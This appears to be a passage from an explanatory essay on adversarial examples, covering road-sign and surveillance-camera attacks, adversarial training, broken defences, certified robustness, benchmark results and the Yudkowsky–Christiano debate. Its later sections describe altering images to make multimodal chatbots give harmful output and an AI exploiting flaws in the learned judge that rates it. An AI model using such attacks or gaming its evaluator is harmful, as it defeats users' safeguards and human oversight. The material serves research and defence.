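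The criticism also affects how researchers measure security. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that adversarial training had made robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their attack could change the background freely, except immediately around the digit, and left the digit itself alone. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Even drawing a line across the image at a random angle worked. The attacker typically needed only about six queries to the model and no knowledge of its weights, design or training data.

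None of this counts against the worry about understanding. Gilmer and colleagues criticize only work that claims to improve security, and Frosst thinks adversarial examples show that a neural network "is doing something very different than we are".

Researchers have since moved somewhat closer to the sceptics' view. According to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), in work on language models the attacker can often write any prompt, or even retrain the model. But chatbots that accept pictures may supply the example that was missing in 2018. Communications of the ACM describes altered images as a way to get harmful output from such systems. An attacker who wants other people to pass a picture to a chatbot benefits if they see nothing odd about it.

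### What an altered sign can do that a missing one cannot

Those who take the road-sign threat seriously reply that a subtle attack has advantages over a crude one. A subtly altered sign may escape notice, affect only machines, give the attacker an excuse, or work on many vehicles at once.

Drivers who know a junction will notice that its stop sign is missing, and road workers will replace it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack might last longer. McAfee's taped speed limit sign is some evidence for this, since many people did not realise it had been altered. Most of the patterns that still work when the camera moves are much easier to see than a two-inch strip of tape, though people may take them for graffiti.

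There is stronger evidence that an attack can affect machines without affecting people. Posters generated by Ma and colleagues made two production cars display false signs, although most people saw no real sign in such pictures. This selectivity would matter to someone who wanted to harm one company's cars or embarrass the company, whereas knocking down a stop sign would endanger every driver. But the man who trapped robotaxis in Denver got the same selectivity from traffic cones, because a human driver can get out and move a cone.

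Frosst's remark also covers only attacks that hide a sign. Removing a sign cannot make a car brake on an open road, so an attacker who wants that needs a false sign, though not necessarily an adversarial one. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling T-shirts with speed limit signs, and the drone that misled a driver-assistance camera in Israel projected an ordinary sign onto a wall. An adversarial sign's only advantage over these is that people find it harder to recognise.

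Deniability is a plausible reason to use an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attacker might benefit from it, and a piece of tape or a strange poster is easier to explain away than a sawn-off signpost. But no public case shows that deniability has ever helped an attacker.

A missing sign also affects every car that passes, so an adversarial pattern has an advantage over removing a sign in affecting many vehicles only if someone can copy it to many places and it keeps working. Goodfellow (2018) stressed that an attacker who finds one mistake can use it repeatedly. That may be realistic for a single car model, because the cars share their software. Wang and colleagues' attacks gave the same result on every repeat of a drive, but nearly all of them failed, so an attacker can't expect one pattern to work across different models.

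### People who want to avoid the cameras

The clearest motive for an attack is to avoid unwanted surveillance. Flock Safety sells cameras that log passing vehicles for American police forces. The company says its system reads number plates and can also identify a car by its make, colour, damage, roof rack or stickers. Drivers can't opt out, and hiding the plate would not be enough to avoid identification.

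Bill Swearingen, a security specialist from Kansas City, set out to defeat an earlier step, in which software detects a car or a person in a picture. According to TechSpot, he became uneasy about cameras tracking people at a protest he attended in 2025. He used reinforcement learning to train a program that learns from the results of its own attempts. It draws a pattern, checks whether detection software still recognises the object underneath, changes the pattern and tries again. After about 31 million tests, Swearingen said that the program's patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detectors he had tried.

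Swearingen could also study the target model itself, which Wang's group couldn't do when they attacked production cars. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that he extracted the model file from Flock's cameras. The file's name refers to YOLO v5, a detector that anyone can download, so he didn't have to hope that a pattern made for another model would transfer.

In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, he and the YouTube channel Donut Media drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in one of the patterns past a Flock camera. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports that the camera recorded the Yaris but did not classify it as a car, and notes that this was a single public test.

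A fuller account in September reported weaker results. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes Donut Media's tests with the same model of car. When the car had no wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only when its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to bring the figure below that. When the pattern covered only the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

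So the demonstration is good evidence that a pattern can defeat a surveillance camera in use, but poor evidence that drivers can rely on one. It's also hard to tell how much the calculated pattern contributed once the windows were covered, because Carscoops mentions no test with a plain wrap over the same area. Such gaps are common in this field. According to Biometric Update, a review by researchers from Microsoft, Harvard and elsewhere found that physical testing was minimal and often an afterthought.

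Even a perfect wrap would not hide a car from a person. The pattern could interfere with software that logs everyone, but it would make the Yaris easy to pick out in recorded footage, which might help a detective looking for that particular car. That may be acceptable to Swearingen, who objects to automatic tracking, but it would be a disadvantage for someone the police were looking for, such as a bank robber.

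Others have tried to make the patterns less conspicuous or more useful:

- The journalist Benn Jordan showed a clear sticker that leaves a number plate readable to people but confuses the software.
- Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, put the pattern on a frame around the plate, and asked whether attackers with few resources could defeat a plate reader without breaking the law.
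- *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing* (2025) describes a black T-shirt that looks ordinary until a heating unit brings out the hidden pattern, in under a minute.
- Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* reports on clothes by the designer Kate Rose that have number plates printed on them. Plate readers record the clothes as cars, which is an appearing attack meant to fill the database with rubbish.

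By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103 for Swearingen's patterned clothing, after he asked for $5,000. The pledges show demand for the clothes, but they don't show that the clothes work. 404 Media reports that in Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert made a camouflage shirt after police installed cameras with object recognition near a busy subway station.

Yet most people who act against these cameras still use cruder methods, as the sceptics would predict. Anderson (2026) reports in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* that people have sawn down, painted or shot at the cameras in at least 36 states. One man in Minnesota blocks a camera's view with a sign taped to a roof rake. Gizmodo found that privacy forums most often recommend reflective sprays and plate covers.

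The stop-sign argument leaves out the legal risk of those remedies. Destroying a camera is a crime, and Gizmodo notes that sprays and covers are almost always illegal too, while wearing a patterned shirt is usually legal. The objection that a misread plate only attracts human attention is also weaker here, because nobody checks every car that a camera fails to log. Evading mass surveillance is therefore the best answer so far to why anyone would bother. Armies, which have long used camouflage, have a similar motive, but they would also have good reason to keep a successful pattern secret.

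### Errors that nobody planned

The same cameras make serious mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Anderson reports that one police analysis found the camera had misread the plate in 71% of alerts. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* seems to describe the same result, but reports that cameras in Roseville, California, read plates correctly only 29% of the time. That would be far worse, because it would apply to all the plates the cameras read, not just those that triggered alerts.

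The difference matters because alerts are not a representative sample of readings. When a system looks for something rare, most of its alerts can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose 100,000 cars pass a camera, 20 of them are on a police list, and the camera misreads 1% of plates. If one misreading in 20 matches a plate on the list, the camera produces 50 false alerts and about 20 true ones. About 71% of its alerts are then wrong, although it read 99% of plates correctly.

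Some failures don't come from the classifier alone. Police detained the motoring journalist Joel Feder after a camera flagged his borrowed car as stolen. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes what appears to be Feder's account, which says the plate read "34 10 DTM" but the police had told the system to look for "34 DTM". Flock said its software had correctly found what the police asked for, so a more robust image classifier might not have helped him.

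Ordinary changes to a picture can also cause the kind of errors attackers look for. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) fooled classifiers by rotating and shifting photographs. Trying many combinations worked better than using the gradient to choose them. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around the background of a scene sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a standard test of such weaknesses. It applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet pictures, including blur, snow, fog and digital compression, each at five strengths. Classifiers that scored well on clean pictures did much worse on the damaged ones.

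Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that accidental and deliberate errors are closely connected. Take one photograph and make many copies, adding random noise with a typical size of σ to every pixel value. Suppose the classifier mislabels a share μ of the copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the photograph, the distance to the nearest error is

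*d* = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is, as in the argument about spheres, the point on a bell curve below which a share μ of it lies. The formula works because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part follows a bell curve of width σ, however many pixels the image has. All the rest of the noise moves the copy sideways.

For an image with 150,528 pixel values and σ of 0.1, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × 388, or 39. If the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, and the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away. An attacker who knows the direction can succeed with a perturbation about 170 times shorter than the noise. Spread evenly over the image, the perturbation changes each pixel value by less than a sixth of one brightness step. Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers roughly fitted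 this relationship, so we should expect a classifier that makes even occasional mistakes in noise to have adversarial examples nearby.

The formula also shows why researchers need to treat accidental and worst-case errors separately. Suppose engineers cut a classifier's error rate in random noise from 1% to one in a billion. Noise would almost never fool the classifier, but the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.6. An attacker would need a perturbation less than three times as long as before, and people still couldn't see it. So even if random testing establishes that a classifier is reliable in fog, for example, an attacker may still be able to fool it.

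For a car company, rare accidental errors may still be the larger problem. If a million cars each pass 20 signs a day and misread one in 100,000, they make 200 mistakes a day with no attacker involved. Most mistakes that last a single frame will be harmless, because the tracker bridges the gap. An accident is more like an attack when its cause stays in view, as with the stripes of a fence, which can keep giving a stereo camera the wrong distance.

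How much to spend on each kind of error depends on how often attackers turn up. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on normal inputs by *c* percentage points and raises it on attacked inputs by *g*. If all mistakes are equally costly, the defence is worth having only when the share of inputs that come from attackers is more than

*c* / (*c* + *g*)

With a loss of 4 points and a gain of 36, that share is 10%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence became worthwhile when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A spam filter easily faces attackers that often, but a car's sign reader almost certainly doesn't. Without an attacker, a defence that makes the sign reader slightly worse on ordinary signs could cause more accidents than it prevents.

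Gilmer and colleagues treat a drop in ordinary accuracy as a loss of security. An attacker can keep submitting unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong, and users of an app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog found its mistakes in much this way, without any expertise. Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on part of this. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, tries only one of the possible perturbations and usually finds an error. His argument seems right for a determined attacker, but the frequency of errors is a better guide to how often the system will fail when nobody is attacking it.

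### What laws and standards ask for

European law covers both kinds of error. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must cope with faults and inconsistencies in their surroundings. Where appropriate, their makers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The word "appropriate" leaves room for a system with known weaknesses and sensible safeguards. An opinion piece from the University of Edinburgh calls resilience to such attacks an impossibly high bar, but it would be one only if the law demanded immunity.

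Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 does apply to some surveillance systems, including many that identify people remotely by their faces. The makers of those systems will have to consider attacks by people trying to protect their privacy, so a rule meant to make AI safer may also make surveillance harder to avoid.

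None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as face identification, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The main international rule on car cybersecurity is UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new vehicles. It requires manufacturers to identify cyber risks, reduce them and monitor attacks throughout a vehicle's life. A manufacturer could include altered signs among these risks, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a set of signs that every car must read correctly.

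NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and describes the limits of the available protections. Gilmer and colleagues found that papers on defences lacked this information about attackers. The taxonomy sets no pass mark, so a company that follows it still has to decide which attackers are realistic and how many errors it can accept.

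## Have better training and larger models removed the weakness?

Better training and larger models have reduced the weakness but haven't removed it. An ordinary classifier gets essentially every CIFAR-10 photograph wrong when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the usual limit in these tests. The best-defended classifiers get about 75% of the altered photographs right, well below what people seem to manage.

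### Training against an attacker

Most of that gain comes from adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to fool it as it learns. One formula describes it, with the attacker's problem placed inside the trainer's:

minimise over θ: average over all training images of [ maximum over δ of error(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

As before, θ stands for the weights and δ for a perturbation within the budget. The part in brackets is the attack, a search for the perturbation that most increases the error on one image. The trainer then looks for weights that keep this worst-case error low. Each change to the weights also changes which perturbations are worst, so the attack has to be run again.

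Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical recipe for a budget of 8/255:

1. Take a batch of images and give each one a small random perturbation.
2. Run projected gradient descent for ten steps, moving every pixel value by 2/255 each time.
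3. Adjust the weights to lower a mixture of the errors on the altered and the original images, then move on to the next batch.

If the training works, an attacker has to change what the picture shows. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a digit classifier that Mądry's group trained this way. It resisted attacks until the straight-line length of the perturbation reached about 4, and by then the attack was visibly erasing part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 7 or a 4.

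Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that building a whole robust network takes 3 to 30 times as much as building an ordinary one. They saved computation by using small images and a one-step attack for most of the training, then finishing with full-size images and a three-step attack. In one test, halving the width and height of the early images cut the computation by 75%, and the finished classifier lost only 2.5 percentage points of clean accuracy and 2 points of robust accuracy.

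Adversarial training also needs far more pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls significantly. Researchers now avoid this by training on millions of extra pictures made with an image generator. Wu, Song and colleagues measured the effect on one network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Its robust accuracy was 56.9% with only the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 training photographs, and 73.8% with nine generated pictures for every original one.

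The drawback of robust classifiers that matters most to users is lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. For ImageNet, it matched all 30 robust classifiers with ordinarily trained ones of the same network design, and the robust ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. The true loss may be larger, because robust classifiers often have extra training pictures that the ordinary ones lacked. According to the theory of non-robust features, accuracy falls because adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore useful evidence, such as a faint texture that helps to identify cats.

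Training a classifier to resist attacks can even make it less accurate in bad weather. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier got 74.4% right, and three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, such as blur and noise, but the loss of accuracy in fog would matter to a car maker deciding whether to use it.

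### Why so many defences failed

Adversarial training is one of many proposed defences, and most of the others have a poor record. A robust accuracy score reflects only the attacks someone tried, so the true figure may be lower, and the researchers who invent a defence are not always the best at attacking it.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many defences, demonstrated an extreme case in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A paper at a top security conference had presented a defended CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy on clean images. When Carlini ran the attack from the paper's own code, accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%. An attack should increase errors, so he changed one character in the code to reverse the attack's direction along the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

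The defence had made the gradient point the wrong way without making the classifier any harder to fool. Other defences have failed for related reasons. Croce and colleagues exclude three common types from their ranking because they usually hinder gradient-based attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

- Some defences have a gradient of zero. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if the program skipped that step.
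- Others behave randomly, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient from one run may be useless on the next, but an attacker can average over many runs, much as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle averaged over viewpoints.
- A third type runs a search of its own to clean up each image before classifying it. The many steps of that search make the gradient hard to compute.

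An attack designed around a particular defence is called adaptive, and designing one takes skill and time. AutoAttack, the standard test since 2020, is a compromise that runs four attacks on every image, including one that doesn't use gradients. It often lowers published scores. In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter reported a robust accuracy of about 58% for an adversarially trained classifier, and AutoAttack reduced it to 53.4%. That drop is small compared with the collapse in Carlini's example, and this kind of difference is why adversarial training has survived when other defences haven't.

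Carlini took this history as a warning for AI safety because image classifiers are the easy case. Everyone agrees what a wrong label is, and an attacker can follow the gradient to find one. He said that he could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but that he didn't think anyone knew how to do this for a language model. Nobody has a formula for whether an answer helps someone build a bomb. He also argued for testing against attackers even when none is expected, because a failure that someone can't cause on purpose is very unlikely to happen by chance.

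### Proofs instead of attacks

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer for a given image. The proof covers all such perturbations, including any that a better attack might find.

For a linear classifier, the proof is a short calculation. Suppose an image has two pixel values, 0.6 and 0.3. The classifier's score is three times the first minus twice the second, and a positive score means "cat". The score here is 1.2. If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.1, the worst they can do is lower the first to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.4, which gives a score of 0.7. That is still positive, so no attack within this limit can change the answer, and there is no need to test any.

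One way to extend this to a deep network is to pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers. The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two units in a layer both copy the same pixel, whose value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The difference between the units is always zero, but a program that keeps only the two ranges has to allow for any difference from −0.2 to 0.2. After many layers, the program may be unable to prove that an image is safe even when it is.

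Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof. The true robust accuracy is at least that high, and no higher than the accuracy under attack.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, works with any classifier. The program makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the noise has a typical size of σ per pixel value and a share *p* of the copies get that label, no perturbation with a straight-line length below

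σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. This is the formula that relates errors in noise to the nearest adversarial example, turned into a guarantee. With σ at 0.1 and *p* at 99%, the guaranteed distance is again about 0.23, a change too small to see in an ImageNet picture. The program can only estimate *p* from a sample of copies, so there is also a small chance that the guarantee is wrong.

Certified defences are still far behind adversarial training in scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows the usual practice of testing a seven-layer network, with budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. *LipShiFT* (2025) certifies a vision transformer, a more modern type of network. Its budget is a straight-line distance of 36/255, which averages less than one brightness step per pixel value in a CIFAR-10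 photograph.

The proof also leaves out most of what an attacker could do to a road sign, because it covers only changes within the budget. It doesn't cover a sticker, a rotation or fog. It also applies to one image at a time, so a proof for every test photograph guarantees nothing about the next picture a camera takes. A program could check each new picture as it arrives, but this would show only that the answer is stable, since a classifier that labelled everything "cat" would also pass.

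### The best scores so far

As of late 2026, the highest reliable score on CIFAR-10 appears to be the 74.97% that Wu and colleagues reported in 2025. Bunzel gives 75.28% for a classifier called MeanSparse, but Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%. On ImageNet, the highest score is 71.0%, from Wang and colleagues' AdvXL. AdvXL's clean accuracy comes from the project's model table, in UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). All figures below are for AutoAttack, with a limit on how much each pixel value can change.

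| Images and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest in RobustBench | 78.62% | 59.68% |
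| ImageNet, 4/255 | AdvXL, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The robust ImageNet classifiers are more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered photographs only because the ordinary one, ResNet-50, is a small, old network. The best ordinary classifiers reach 91.0% on ImageNet and 99.5% on CIFAR-10, so robustness still comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Robustness is also harder to achieve with more categories. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, Wu's group reached a robust accuracy of only 44.07%.

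AdvXL is the best evidence that size helps. It has a billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest earlier robust classifiers, and it learned from about a billion pictures and their captions. Its score was 11.4 points above the previous record. It also partly withstood attacks it had never trained against. Accuracy was 70.4% when the attacker had to keep the straight-line length of the perturbation below 2. It was 46.7% when the rule instead capped the sum of all the changes at 75. That cap lets an attacker turn a few dozen pixel values from black to white, which is closer to what a sticker does.

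Progress on CIFAR-10 has been much slower. The best score was about 66% in 2020, 71% in 2023 and 75% in 2025. In his talk, Carlini calls this a plateau and says that in 2020, a line drawn through the results would have predicted about 90% within a few years.

### How far more computing power would go

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, asked whether CIFAR-10 was unsolved simply because nobody had trained a large enough classifier. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. In its simplest form, for perfectly realistic generated pictures, it is

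error = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second. Nothing shrinks *E*, which is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

According to the formula, the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had learned from. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, then beat it by about one percentage point. With more computation, the group reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

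Its long-range forecast was that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The group's own large training runs used a little over 10²¹ operations. The forecast extrapolates across more than eight powers of ten and assumes that training methods stay the same, so the 3,000-year figure matters less than the general conclusion that scale alone is a very slow remedy on CIFAR-10.

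The researchers then looked at why accuracy would stop at 90%. Their best classifier had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team labeled those images, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. The researchers assumed that people would get all the other images right, which put average human accuracy on the full set at 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

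People did badly because some of the pictures no longer matched their labels. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, an attacker who has to fool a robust classifier can make a blurry horse look like something else by changing pixel values by 8/255. The group judged 727 of the images invalid for this reason. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. A defence certified at 8/255 would still have to classify such pictures as "horse", which would also be an error.

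Leaving out the invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. So part of the shortfall in the published scores comes from a flaw in the test, but the larger part is real. The human figures are rough because they come from only three people, all of them authors, and the perturbations were made to fool the network rather than people.

Since then, the CIFAR-10 record has risen by just over one percentage point. Wu and colleagues used a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, but most of their gain came from a larger model and five times as much training, which raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. Better methods may do more. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes using an image generator's internal features, as well as its pictures, to guide adversarial training. This raised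 both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The forecast of 10³⁰ operations leaves out improvements of this kind.

### Chatbots that look at pictures

Many people now use image recognition through chatbots. These multimodal models, which take pictures as well as text, usually have an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into lists of numbers for the language model to process. An attacker can alter a picture of a panda until the encoder's output resembles its output for a dog. The language model then describes a dog, even though it may be working perfectly.

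Adversarial training of the encoder helps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compares three versions of the freely available model LLaVA-v1.5. The first has an ordinary encoder. The second has an encoder adversarially fine-tuned at a budget of 2/255. The third had adversarial training at 8/255, both when its encoder was first trained on web images and when the whole model was trained to follow instructions. Robustness rose strongly with the amount of adversarial training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) extends such tests to seven encoders, including AdvXL's, at 4/255 and 8/255.

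Another possible defence is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. In January 2025, Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with the company's o1 reasoning models, which had no special training against the attacks. Longer reasoning lowered the success rate of many text-based attacks, sometimes almost to zero, though there were exceptions. The study also included pictures altered without access to the model under attack.

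Reasoning may help less when the attack is on a picture, because if the encoder has already represented the panda as a dog, the language model has nothing correct to reason about. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reuses OpenAI's picture task and argues that longer reasoning helps more when the encoder is robust, because enough of the picture's true content then reaches the language model. Besides the LLaVA versions, it covers Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and InternVL 3.5.

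All of these are open models, and none is among the strongest systems of late 2026. The best evidence on commercial systems is still the work by Nie and colleagues, whose perturbations often transferred to versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. So making models much larger and training them on much more data was not enough to remove the weakness. But companies replace their models every few months, and these results may not hold for the newest ones. Independently testing the newest models with small perturbations and different amounts of reasoning time would be more informative than another point on CIFAR-10.

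### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2018, the influential AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made predictions about this. Commenting on a summary of Christiano's research plans, Yudkowsky named the difficulty of robust machine learning as one of their two critical disagreements. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes both men and takes its title from Yudkowsky's word for the odd regions where a network's rule departs from the intended one.

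Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to keep producing such squiggles. He predicted that when people began trying to build human-level AI with machine learning, every competitive classifier would still have errors that a powerful intelligence could find. He also wrote that "you cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", by which he meant any amount the universe could actually supply.

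Christiano guessed that labelling every perturbed version of a photograph correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than labelling most photographs correctly. A robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary between classes because it has to keep every perturbation within the allowed size on the same side as the original training photograph, while an ordinary classifier only has to get the photograph itself on the right side. He thought adversarial training would probably work given enough capacity and data.

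Yudkowsky has been right about timing. Several companies say they are trying to build human-level AI, while the best classifier of tiny photographs in ten categories still gets a quarter of them wrong under attack. Finding those errors doesn't take a powerful intelligence, since a free program called AutoAttack can do it.

Christiano was right that larger networks and more data help. Both have repeatedly raised robust accuracy, and AdvXL's jump on ImageNet came almost entirely from scale. His prediction is hard to refute, however, because anyone can explain a disappointing score by saying that the network wasn't big enough. The Livermore forecast is the nearest thing to a test. If it is correct, adversarial training would eventually match people on CIFAR-10, as Christiano expected, but it would take around 10³⁰ operations. That is so impractical for an image classifier that Yudkowsky's pessimism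 is the better practical guide unless methods improve. But that much computation is physically possible, so the forecast does count against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim.

Davis, who wrote the essay, leaned towards Christiano's view in 2024. The experiments by Gaziv and colleagues encouraged him to think that better and perhaps more expensive methods might remove the weakness after all.

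Results from 2026 are more mixed, with real progress in the direction Christiano predicted but a long way left to go. Salvatore and colleagues measured the variety of images that a network accepts as one category. That variety fell to about 250 dimensions in the most robust networks, compared with about 10 for real photographs on the same measure. For a few categories in those networks, a search that began with random noise ended in a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but in nearly all other cases it ended in something that still looked like noise to a person.

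The two men also made somewhat different predictions. Christiano's reply was about small changes to natural photographs, while Yudkowsky meant any input that a clever search could find. A classifier could meet Christiano's standard and still fail Yudkowsky's. Reznik and colleagues found signs of this when classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 often disagreed with people about the team's generated pictures.

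Yudkowsky's standard is more relevant to AI safety, because a system training against a learned judge isn't limited to small perturbations. As a commenter on Davis's essay argued in detail, adversarial training needs a rule for what the attacker may do and correct labels for whatever the attacker produces. Researchers can label altered photographs without rating each one, by assuming that a slightly altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda. But a powerful AI might propose a plan or behaviour unlike any example that people have rated. People would have to rate such proposals themselves, which is slow and expensive, and the commenter worried that human judgement might have adversarial examples too.
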